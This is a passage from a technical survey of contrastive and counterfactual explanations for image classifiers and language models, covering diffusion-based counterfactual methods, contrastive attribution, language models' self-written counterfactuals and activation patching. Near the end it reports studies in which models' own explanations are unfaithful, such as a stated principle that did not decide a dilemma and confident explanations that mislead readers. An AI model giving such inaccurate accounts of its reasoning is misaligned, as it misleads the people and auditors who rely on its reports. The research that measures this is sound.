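With ordinary classifiers, this still produced hardly any visible change. Augustin and colleagues therefore add a second, robust classifier. They calculate the direction that most increases the foil's probability under the robust classifier and, if necessary, turn it until it is within a fixed angle of the corresponding direction for the classifier they want to explain. If the angle is below 90 degrees, a small enough step still makes the foil more probable under the classifier being explained. However, the image may then partly show features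 that the robust classifier uses. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids using a robust classifier by first locating the important region and then pruning the gradient.

Two other early methods handle the noise differently. DiME, from *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), generates a clean image for the classifier at every step, which is slow. A faster version only estimates the clean image, and *FiRe* (2026) warns that errors in this estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable. ACE makes an adversarial change but passes the gradient through the diffusion model, which filters out much of what looks unrealistic. ACE then restores original pixels wherever it can.

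### Limiting where the edit can go

A realistic counterfactual can still be hard to interpret if it changes many things. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier classified it as a bulbul. The method changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. A viewer could easily attribute the new label to whichever change fits what they already believe.

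The RCSB method redraws only a chosen region of the image and leaves every other pixel unchanged. The user can draw the region by hand, or the program can select the parts of the image with the highest feature attributions. In one photograph of a cat, changing either the paws or the snout was enough to make the classifier output "tiger". *MaskDiME* (2026) instead updates the region during the edit, using the classifier's gradients.

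*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent method here. It saves time by editing a compressed version of the image, starting from a mixture of 60% original and 40% noise. A network predicts the direction from this mixture towards a realistic image. The change that would move the classifier towards the foil may partly point the opposite way. CLEAR weakens only that opposing part, and does so more when the conflict is stronger. In a test on smiles, removing the opposing part entirely reduced the share of images with a changed output from 99.6% to 95.6%, while keeping all of it made the images less realistic.

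CLEAR also limits the edit to one connected region, which it recalculates at each step, and copies the original pixels back everywhere else. Zeng and colleagues compare it with earlier methods on photographs of faces, where the foil is smiling or not smiling, and of zebras and sorrels. The flip rate is the validity over all the images tested. FID measures the statistical distance between the edited images and real ones, so lower is better. Similarity compares each edited image with its original, and higher is better.

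| Method | Smile: flip rate | Zebra and sorrel: flip rate | Zebra and sorrel: FID | Zebra and sorrel: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 0% | 222.9 | 0.19 |
| ACE (the better of two versions at flipping) | 95.0% | 81.0% | 67.7 | 0.90 |
| DVCE | not given | 57.8% | 33.1 | 0.62 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 94.7% | 8.0 | 0.88 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 99.7% | 32.5 | 0.94 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 99.9% | 24.3 | 0.96 |

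In 2022, DiME could already edit faces easily, but it had difficulty turning one animal into another. CLEAR now succeeds at both almost every time, and it ran 58 times as fast as DiME on the smile task. RCSB's images have the best FID, although methods that leave much of the picture unchanged have an advantage on that measure. Zeng and colleagues tested only two facial attributes and three pairs of animals, so CLEAR's performance on other images, such as medical scans, is less certain.

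### Finding attributes that matter across many images

All of these methods explain single decisions. StylEx, which a Google team introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), instead looks for visible attributes that affect a classifier's output on many images. Its generator, StyleGAN2, builds an image from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes one visible property, such as whether an animal's mouth is open.

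An ordinary generator is not specifically trained to reproduce the details that a particular classifier uses. StylEx therefore trains the generator together with an encoder, which turns a real photograph into a code from which the generator can redraw it. The generator also receives the classifier's output for the photograph. Training penalises the system if the redrawn image looks different from the original or if the classifier gives it a different output.

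StylEx then changes each style coordinate in both directions on a set of images and measures the average effect on the score for the foil. It keeps the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the images on which that coordinate worked well, and repeats the process on the rest.

The team tested this on classifiers that were at least 95% accurate, using 1,000 images for each classifier and changing up to ten attributes per image. They also showed people two animations of one attribute and asked which of two other animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

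| Classifier | Flip rate | Flip rate if the generator's training ignores the classifier | Correct matches by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 96% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 93% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | not tested |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 92% |
| Diabetic macular edema, an eye disease | 100% | 0% | not tested |

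Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 attributes to flip 94% of those images.

Other participants described attributes from the face and cat-and-dog classifiers in one to four words. For all but one attribute, everyone's descriptions had at least one word in common. Everyone used "glasses", for example, for the attribute with the largest effect on perceived age. People could therefore name most of what StylEx found, at least for familiar subjects. The team did not ask laypeople to name attributes of leaves or retinas.

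An attribute with a large average effect may matter little for a particular image. For one face, the five attributes that most affected perceived age were not the ones with the largest average effect. StylEx can also rank the attributes for a single image, which gives a local explanation using the same attributes as the global one.

### One direction for every image

In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) look for a single change that works on a whole dataset. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which represents an image by a short code (typically 512 numbers) and a noise pattern that holds minor details. Adding the same list of numbers to the codes of different images moves them all in the same direction.

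The search needs only one image. Sobieski and Biecek make many small random changes to its code, generate the resulting images, and record the classifier's output for each one and how different it looks from the original. They train a small network to predict both from the code. The gradient of this network gives the direction that best moves the output towards the foil while keeping the image similar. As in GLOBE-CE, the direction is the same for every image, but the distance varies by image. The method doesn't need access to the classifier's weights.

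On CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity faces, one direction flipped 97.5% of a smile classifier's outputs and another flipped 96.0% of an age classifier's. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the flip rate was about 91% for lung opacity and for fluid around the lungs, 89% for medical devices, 78% for partly collapsed lungs and 75% for lung lesions.

The directions are harder to describe than StylEx's attributes. Sobieski and Biecek inspected the age direction and found it difficult to name one attribute that it changed in every face. It altered the skin and the area around the mouth in a woman's face, but the upper lip in two men's faces, perhaps because older men in the data more often have moustaches. The direction has almost complete coverage, but a person can learn little from it about what the classifier uses.

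There is more than one such direction. Sobieski and Biecek started from five different faces and found directions that flipped 96.4% of outputs on average, but differed in how they changed the skin, eyes and chin. Any one of these directions would give a misleading account of what the classifier depends on.

Another approach starts with named attributes. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, score how necessary and how sufficient each facial attribute is for an output. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that an "attractiveness" classifier was biased with respect to pale skin but not necklace-wearing. These results are easy to read, but the approach only tests attributes that someone has already thought of.

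### A classifier that used beards to judge hair colour

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, found one in a classifier they had trained to recognise blond hair. Their method, SCE, finds one counterfactual and then blocks the change it made, so the next one has to change something else. For this classifier, one kind of counterfactual darkened the hair, as expected. Another changed features associated with men or women, for example by adding a beard, and the classifier's output switched from "blond" to "not blond". Presumably few of the blond people in the training photographs were men.

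A single counterfactual per photograph could easily have missed this. If it had only darkened the hair, the classifier would have seemed to work as intended.

### Does the edit show the classifier or the generator?

The usual objection to these methods is that an edit may show what the generator can produce rather than what the classifier uses. For the eye-disease classifier, a generator trained without using the classifier produced only healthy retinas, so no edit could show the signs of disease. A generator can also add features that the classifier doesn't use. If it has learned that grey hair and wrinkles go together, it may add both when only the hair affects the classifier's output.

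When an edit to an image flips the classifier's output, the most noticeable change may not be the cause, because the edit may also contain a faint adversarial pattern.

Augustin and colleagues reduce one source of bias by using a diffusion model that has not learned the classes, so that information about the foil comes from classifiers. Some other methods use a generator that has learned the classes. *DocVCE* (2025), which explains classifiers of document images, compares the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, with what the generator has learned about the class, and filters out gradients that don't match. This helps against adversarial patterns, but it could also hide a real quirk of the classifier that the generator doesn't share.

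Restricting the edit to one region gives a stronger guarantee about what caused the flip. If only the bird's head has changed, something about the head must be the cause, though it could be the beak, the colour or an invisible pattern. But the choice of region can also hide a cause. CLEAR keeps only the largest connected area at each step, so if a classifier relied on both a mouth and a mark in the corner, the edit might change only the mouth.

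Sobieski and Biecek instead check the edit after making it, by estimating how much each changed pixel affected the model's output along the path from the original image to the edited one. In one face, almost all of the estimated effect came from the teeth and the tip of the nose, although the edit had also altered the eyes and a hair clip.

Bender and colleagues test whether a counterfactual that flips the classifier's decision also flips the decision of a second network, which they train to imitate the classifier from different starting weights. A faint pattern that works only because of the first network's particular weights will probably fail on the second. They also plant shortcuts, so that they know what a good explanation should reveal. For example, they add a copyright tag to the corner of face photographs so that it correlates with smiling. A simulated user who knows about the shortcut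 then uses the counterfactuals to correct the training data. The last column shows how many of the classifier's errors this correction removes on photographs without the planted link.

| Method | Flip rate | Flips that also worked on the second network | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |

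DiME flipped most of the outputs, but only about one flip in eight passed the second test, and its counterfactuals were almost useless for repairing the classifier. High flip rates, including CLEAR's near-perfect ones, are therefore weak evidence that a method shows what the classifier uses. Realism and similarity scores don't test this either.

The second test probably favours SCE, because SCE itself uses an imitation of the classifier to search. The experiments with planted shortcuts are better evidence. In another experiment, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier on images of a square whose brightness was linked to that of the background, and the classifier learned to use the background. SCE's counterfactuals changed the background about as often as they should have, while DiME's never did.

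SCE did worse on tissue samples from two hospitals. All the malignant training samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from the other. SCE flipped 53% of the outputs, and the corrections removed only 22% of the errors, even though the simulated user knew exactly what to look for. That was still the best result of the four methods.

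## How are a language model's outputs explained by contrast, and are the explanations faithful?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and usually picks one with a high score. The vocabulary often contains tens of thousands of tokens, so "why this token?" has far more possible foils than "why did the model refuse Ada?"

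*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continued with "barking". Common attribution methods give most of the credit to "from", the last word of the prompt. This is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". The word that made the difference is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

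### Which words favoured the fact over the foil?

A language model turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers. A gradient measures how much a tiny change in those numbers would change the score of a possible next word. Yin and Neubig calculate the gradient of a difference between two scores instead:

score of the fact − score of the foil

One version of the method multiplies each word's gradient by the numbers that represent the word and adds up the results, which gives one positive or negative number per word. Another version removes each word in turn and measures how much the difference between the scores falls. This is more direct, but it is slower because the model has to run again for every word.

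Take the sentence "Katherine can't help ___", where the fact is "herself" and the foil is "himself". Suppose the words of the prompt have these effects (the numbers are invented):

| Word | Effect on the score of "herself" | Effect on the score of "himself" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| can't | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| help | 4 | 4 | 0 |

An ordinary explanation of why the model predicts "herself" would rank "help" as the most important word. But "help" raises the score of "himself" just as much, so the contrastive explanation leaves only "Katherine".

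Yin and Neubig tested their method on BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For 12 kinds of pair, they wrote rules to pick out the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, such as "Katherine", and checked how high that word ranked in each explanation. For both GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive explanations generally did better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the predicted one.

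This test assumes that the model relies on the word that determines the correct choice in English grammar. If GPT-2 chose "herself" for some other reason, a correct explanation would get a low score.

In another test, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. Contrastive explanations helped slightly: the students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient explanation and 65.6% with the contrastive version.

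Many such explanations together can show how the model makes a whole class of choices. For a fact such as "he", Yin and Neubig calculated explanations against 10,000 foils in 500 sentences, then grouped the foils with similar explanations. "She", "her", "herself" and "hers" fell into one group, so GPT-2 uses similar evidence to choose "he" over each of them. That evidence was often a name, such as "Veronica", or another gendered word. When the fact was "page", plural nouns such as "tabs" and "icons" formed a group. Similarity between GPT-2's representations of words doesn't alone explain these groups, since "he" and "they" are among the words represented most like "she".

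### Keeping only what separates two outputs

Jacovi and colleagues apply the contrast inside a classifier. Just before the output, the classifier has turned the text into a list of numbers, h. Each class has its own list of weights, w, and its score is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. The fact therefore beats the foil by

(w_fact − w_foil) · h

Only the part of h that lies along the direction w_fact − w_foil affects this margin, because any part at right angles to that direction adds the same amount to both scores. Jacovi and colleagues project h onto the direction, which keeps only the part that affects the margin.

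Suppose h is (3, 2) and the classifier judges whether a second sentence follows from a first.

| Class | Weights | Score | Direction separating "follows" from this class | What the projection keeps of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | (2, 1) | 8 | – | – |
| Neutral | (1, 1) | 5 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Contradicts | (2, −1) | 4 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

The output is "follows". Only the first number in h explains why it is not "neutral", and only the second explains why it is not "contradicts". If word overlap between the two sentences affected only the first number, it would matter for one contrast but not the other, much as it did in Jacovi and colleagues' real model. They also found that a negation in the second sentence had an effect of 0.195 on choosing "contradicts" over "follows", but only 0.051 on choosing "contradicts" over "neutral".

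To check the method, they trained a model on texts with planted words that revealed the label, and the method correctly identified those words. But their technique for removing a feature from h erases only information that a linear formula can recover. If the output doesn't change after the removal, the last layer probably didn't use the feature, though an earlier layer may have.

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle et al., 2023) found that models' contrastive and ordinary explanations agreed about equally well with human rationales, which are the words people mark as the reason for a label. In the study, people marked the words in short biographies that showed someone's occupation, with and without a named alternative. The two kinds of explanation may have agreed with people's choices equally well because the words that show someone is a nurse are mostly the same words that show she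 is not a physician.

### What change to the text would flip the output?

A counterfactual for a text has to be another text. Gradient descent can't produce one directly, because it works by small continuous changes, and a word can't be changed gradually from "terrible" to "great". Programs therefore swap or rewrite words and run the model on each result.

MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters introduced in 2020, uses a second language model as an editor. The editor learns to fill gaps in a text to fit a given label. To explain a classifier's output, MiCE blanks out the words with the largest gradients, has the editor fill the gaps to fit the foil, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. It then tries more or fewer blanks to find the smallest edit that changes the output. As with images, some of the changes to the text may reflect the editor rather than the classifier.

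A chatbot's answer has no class label, so it is less clear when a changed prompt has produced a "different" output. In *CELL your Model* (2024), Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar let the user choose a measure of difference, such as whether the new answer contradicts the original. Suppose a chatbot answers "no" to "Can my dog eat grapes?" If changing "grapes" to "carrots" produces "yes", while changing "my" to "a" makes no difference, the explanation is "grapes". The foil is any answer that contradicts the original. Each attempt requires running the chatbot again, so one version of CELL limits the number of attempts.

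Jiang, Bewley and colleagues applied contrastive explanation to reward models in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024). A reward model scores possible answers to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train a language model to write answers that people prefer. To explain why one answer scored higher than another, the method rewrites the answers to alter a chosen quality, such as clarity or harmlessness, and checks whether their order reverses. The results over many prompts show how sensitive the reward model is to each quality. This is a global finding, but its accuracy depends on how well the rewrites change only the chosen quality. For example, a clearer answer may also be shorter, and the change in length could have reversed the order.

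### Counterfactuals that a language model writes itself

All these methods need a search program. A simpler option is to ask the language model how its input would have to change to get a different answer. The reply may be convincing without being faithful, that is, without correctly reflecting what determined the output. But anyone can check a counterfactual by giving the edited text to the same model and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted.

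*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven openly available models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its answer would change to a given target, and then answered the rewritten version. The table gives the share of rewritten questions that produced the target answer. In a "new conversation", the model could not see the earlier exchange.

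| Task | All models, new conversation | Llama 70B, new conversation | Llama 70B, same conversation | Mistral 24B, new conversation | Mistral 24B, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about a person, such as a loan | 33–90% | 90% | 77% | 84% | 90% |
| Income above or below $50,000 | 6–100% | 67% | 99% | 53% | 99% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 65–88% | 88% | 71% | 82% | 100% |
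| Sentiment of film reviews | 42–99% | 94% | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 23–91% | 87% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| School mathematics | 0–13% | 13% | 61% | 0% | 86% |

The range for income leaves out the smaller Gemma model, which hardly ever produced a usable rewrite for that task.

In one mathematics problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds and then doubles the total, which gives 16. When the researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer then becomes 22, but the model answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25. Mathematics was also a stricter test than the others, because the changed problem had to produce an exact number rather than one of a few other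 labels.

Mistral's score on mathematics rose from 0% to 86% when the earlier exchange was included in its context. That exchange contained the target, so the model may have been copying the number from there. A new conversation is the better test because an explanation should describe how the model responds to the edited input alone.

The larger Llama model wrote valid counterfactuals more often than the smaller one on all six datasets, and results were mixed for the other model families. These results don't support the paper's claim that smaller models generally did better.

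High validity can also be misleading. Of the larger Gemma model's counterfactuals for film reviews, 99% were valid, but the average edit amounted to 72% of the text's length. Replacing most of a negative review with praise will usually make it positive, but it reveals little about which words made the original negative.

### Valid or minimal, but seldom both

To tell whether an edit is larger than necessary, you have to know the smallest edit that works. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used tasks with few enough possible inputs to find it. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, with 80 ages and 24 levels of education. The researchers asked each model about all 1,920 combinations, so for any input they could look up the nearest one with a different answer. The other two tasks, on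 house prices and heart disease, had four features each, with 1,600 and 1,936 combinations respectively.

They used two prompts to get counterfactuals from the model. In the first, they asked it only to revise the data so that its answer would change. In the second, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to measure its size. The table shows the share of valid counterfactuals for each prompt, in that order.

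| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% → 50% | 100% → 15% | 100% → 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 15% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89% → 11% | 92% → 13% | 94% → 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93% → 10% | 78% → 21% | 91% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% → 67% | 100% → 18% | 100% → 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% → 52% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 19% |
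| o3 | 100% → 50% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 32% |

When not asked for a small change, the models usually made much larger changes than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 always changed its answer, but they overshot the nearest valid one by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest possible distance on the three tasks. When the aim was a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases. Such a counterfactual doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

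With the request, valid counterfactuals overshot by much less, on average by about 7% or less for every model and task, but most counterfactuals were invalid. The models tended to make changes that were too small to cross the decision boundary. They found the nearest valid counterfactual in 15% of cases on average, up from 3% with the other prompt. An invalid counterfactual can do more harm than an excessive one, because someone who acts on it will expect a different output and not get it.

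Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91% of Llama's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. This suggests that most of these failures did not occur because the model's answers were too unstable to have a clear boundary. The reasoning models chose the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time, so difficulty measuring distance does not alone explain their failures.

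A better explanation is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no explicit attempt to do so. The traces often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. Instructing the model to predict its own answers before choosing a counterfactual raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Ordinary training does little to teach this skill, because it doesn't reward a model for correctly predicting what it would output in another conversation.

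A counterfactual that a language model writes is therefore a guess until someone runs the model on it. MiCE and the searches for tabular data avoid this problem by running the model on each candidate before returning it.

Newer results on validity are more favourable, but they do not resolve its conflict with minimality. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and sentence pairs. The share of edits that changed the answer ranged from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 97%, and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. For the largest model in each family, it was between 82% and 96%. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, but the researchers could not compare them with the smallest edit that would have worked. The models date from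 2024, so the study does not test whether newer ones do better.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence. It rose from about 30% in the smallest models to between 50% and 59% in the largest. Prompting a model to list the important words and then change only those produced the highest agreement with people in 15 of 20 settings, but overall it made the edits less likely to change the model's answer. The prompt made the explanations look more reasonable to people but less faithful to the model, so agreement with human rationales is a poor substitute for testing validity.

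### Does the explanation predict other outputs?

Most explanations that language models write are ordinary statements of reasons rather than counterfactuals, so nobody can check them by running a single edited input. In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed a test that also works for such statements. The test, called counterfactual simulatability, measures whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's output on changed inputs. Suppose the bank tells Ada, "The model refused you because your income is below 50." A reader would predict that the model approved Cara, whose income is 50, and would be wrong.

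A reader can often guess the model's output without any explanation, so a fair test compares predictions made with and without one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure. A predictor, which may be a person or another language model, first sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then tries again with the explanation, which gets credit only for the improvement in prediction. The predictor must predict the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, so the instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warn against assuming that the model will answer correctly.

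Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they supply 9 of the missing 30 points, so the gain is 30%. A negative gain means the explanations are misleading on average.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions about topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For most questions, the changed input was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. Across 7,000 pairs of inputs, every model's explanations made the predictions more accurate, by 4 to 11 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 37%.

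A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain something specific to that model, and not just good general reasons for the answer. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more informative explanations, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

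Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle would have led to the same choice in both cases, so it can't have determined the answer.

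*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with explanations from two Qwen models than without them. After further training, the Qwen models gave confident and specific explanations that were often wrong. These helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. Mayne and colleagues' results were more encouraging, and the paper suggests that the difference may come from the tasks. If so, a model's explanations may be informative about its behaviour on medical records but not on other tasks.

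### From single explanations to a measurement of the model

Each prediction tests one local explanation on one changed input. The average result over thousands of these tests describes the model as a whole, much as coverage does for a shared counterfactual. But the average depends on which changes the researchers choose. Changing one feature at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how features combine, and random edits may produce inputs that make no sense.

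A change can also be too large. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving their weights. If the question is changed to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation does not cover.

Another problem is that a language model may give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore not definitive evidence of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer per input, so some of the apparently misleading explanations may have failed by chance. Repeating each question would show how many failed for this reason.

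The same data can also show where a model's explanations are least reliable. In the income-prediction task, an explanation was about 1.4 times as likely to mislead all five predictors if the changed input had a different level of education. Changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. In this task, at least, the explanations seem to mislead more because the model has difficulty describing how the main features affect its answer than because it is concealing a social bias.

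These scores measure how reliable a model's explanations are, but they don't describe what the model does. A self-explanation can describe the model's behaviour if it states a general rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that claims to refuse a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but stating it accurately would help an auditor see at once which harmless prompts the model would refuse and which dangerous ones it would answer. The claim is also a global explanation, so refusing a single prompt that doesn't contain "bomb" would prove it false.

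## How do contrasts reveal what happens inside a neural network?

Changing a prompt and comparing the answers can show which words affect a language model's answer, but not how the model gets from those words to the answer. Two models could give the same answer to every prompt and still compute it differently. Researchers study the steps in between by contrasting activations, the numbers that the parts of a network compute while it processes an input. They copy activations from one input's run into another's, average the differences in activations between inputs, or compare the activations of two models.

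### Copying one activation

Activation patching starts from a contrast pair, meaning two inputs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the property under study. For example:

- When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
- When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to

The natural next word is "Mary" for the first prompt and "John" for the second. Researchers call the first prompt "clean" and the second "corrupted", where "corrupted" means only that the natural next word is the foil.

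*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The first run processes the clean prompt and saves the activations. The second processes the corrupted prompt. The third repeats the second, but replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the first run. If the output moves from "John", the answer to the corrupted prompt, towards "Mary", the answer to the clean prompt, that component carries some of the information that separates the two.

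To measure the movement, one takes the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John" in each run and calculates

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the fact's score minus the foil's score is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so copying this one activation restored three quarters of the difference between the corrupted and clean runs. An effect of 0 means the patch left the score difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean result. Repeating the patched run for each component shows which ones matter most.

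Probing, an older technique, trains a classifier to read a property off a network's activations, but the network may never use that information. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) therefore distinguishes probing, which measures only a correlation, from patching, which intervenes on the activation.

### A circuit for choosing a name

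*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made naming the indirect object, as in the "Mary" and "John" sentences, a standard test case. The paper studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. On 100,000 indirect-object sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

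Using a form of patching that follows one route through the network at a time, they found a circuit of 26 heads. Three groups do most of the work:

- Duplicate Token Heads detect that a name, here "John", has occurred before.
- S-Inhibition Heads pass this on, which turns later heads away from the repeated name.
- Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads may reduce the model's loss when it is wrong. When they replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages that carried no information about the names, the circuit still produced 87% of the original score difference.

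The circuit also suggested that if the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

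### How the contrast pair decides the answer

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Paired with the same words in Italian, it locates where the model represents the language. Paired with "The Louvre is in", it locates where the model deals with the landmark. They list similar choices for the indirect object, which look like this when the clean prompt has the names Mary, John, John:

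| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | John | which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | which name it is, but not its position |
| Mary, John, Alice | none | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | none | everything involved in the task |

Zhang and Nanda tried two corruptions on GPT-2 small and counted how many of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit stood out.

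| Change to the clean prompt | Name Movers | S-Inhibition Heads | Negative Name Movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last "John" becomes "Mary" | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Both names in the first clause become unrelated names | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

A researcher who used only the first change would conclude that the model mainly identifies which name to avoid, while one who used only the second would conclude that it mainly copies the name. The results probably differ because the second change removes "Mary" from the prompt. Restoring the signal about which name to avoid then can't make the Name Movers produce "Mary", but restoring a head that carries the name itself can.

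The foil matters too because, as with the words of a prompt, taking the difference between its score and the answer's removes anything that raises both equally, such as a head that favours every name. This is partly why Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring that difference. When they measured the probability of "Mary" alone, they missed one of the Negative Name Movers. The corrupted prompt had already reduced that probability to 3%, so a head had little room to lower it further.

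Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a word. This leaves no definite foil and may disrupt the model in ways that no real text would. On clean prompts, the Name Movers gave the right name 58% of their attention on average. With noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the whole score difference after swapping names, but only about half after adding noise.

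Changing the contrast doesn't always change the explanation. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of corrupted input for a model of protein sequences and found that the choice of corruption affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

Good pairs can also be hard to construct. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) had to leave out changes that altered the number of tokens, because the positions in the two prompts no longer matched. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the answer people preferred and the one they rejected as a ready-made pair. Two such answers usually differ in many ways, though, so the patch may trace something other than what people preferred.

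### Enough to restore the answer, or needed to keep it

One can also copy activations the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Copying a clean activation tests whether it is enough to restore the fact, while copying a corrupted one tests whether the model needs the original activation to keep the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree, using an example in which a component C takes its input from A and B, and someone patches only A.

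| | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | nothing changes | the answer is lost |
| C needs only one of them | the answer returns | nothing changes |

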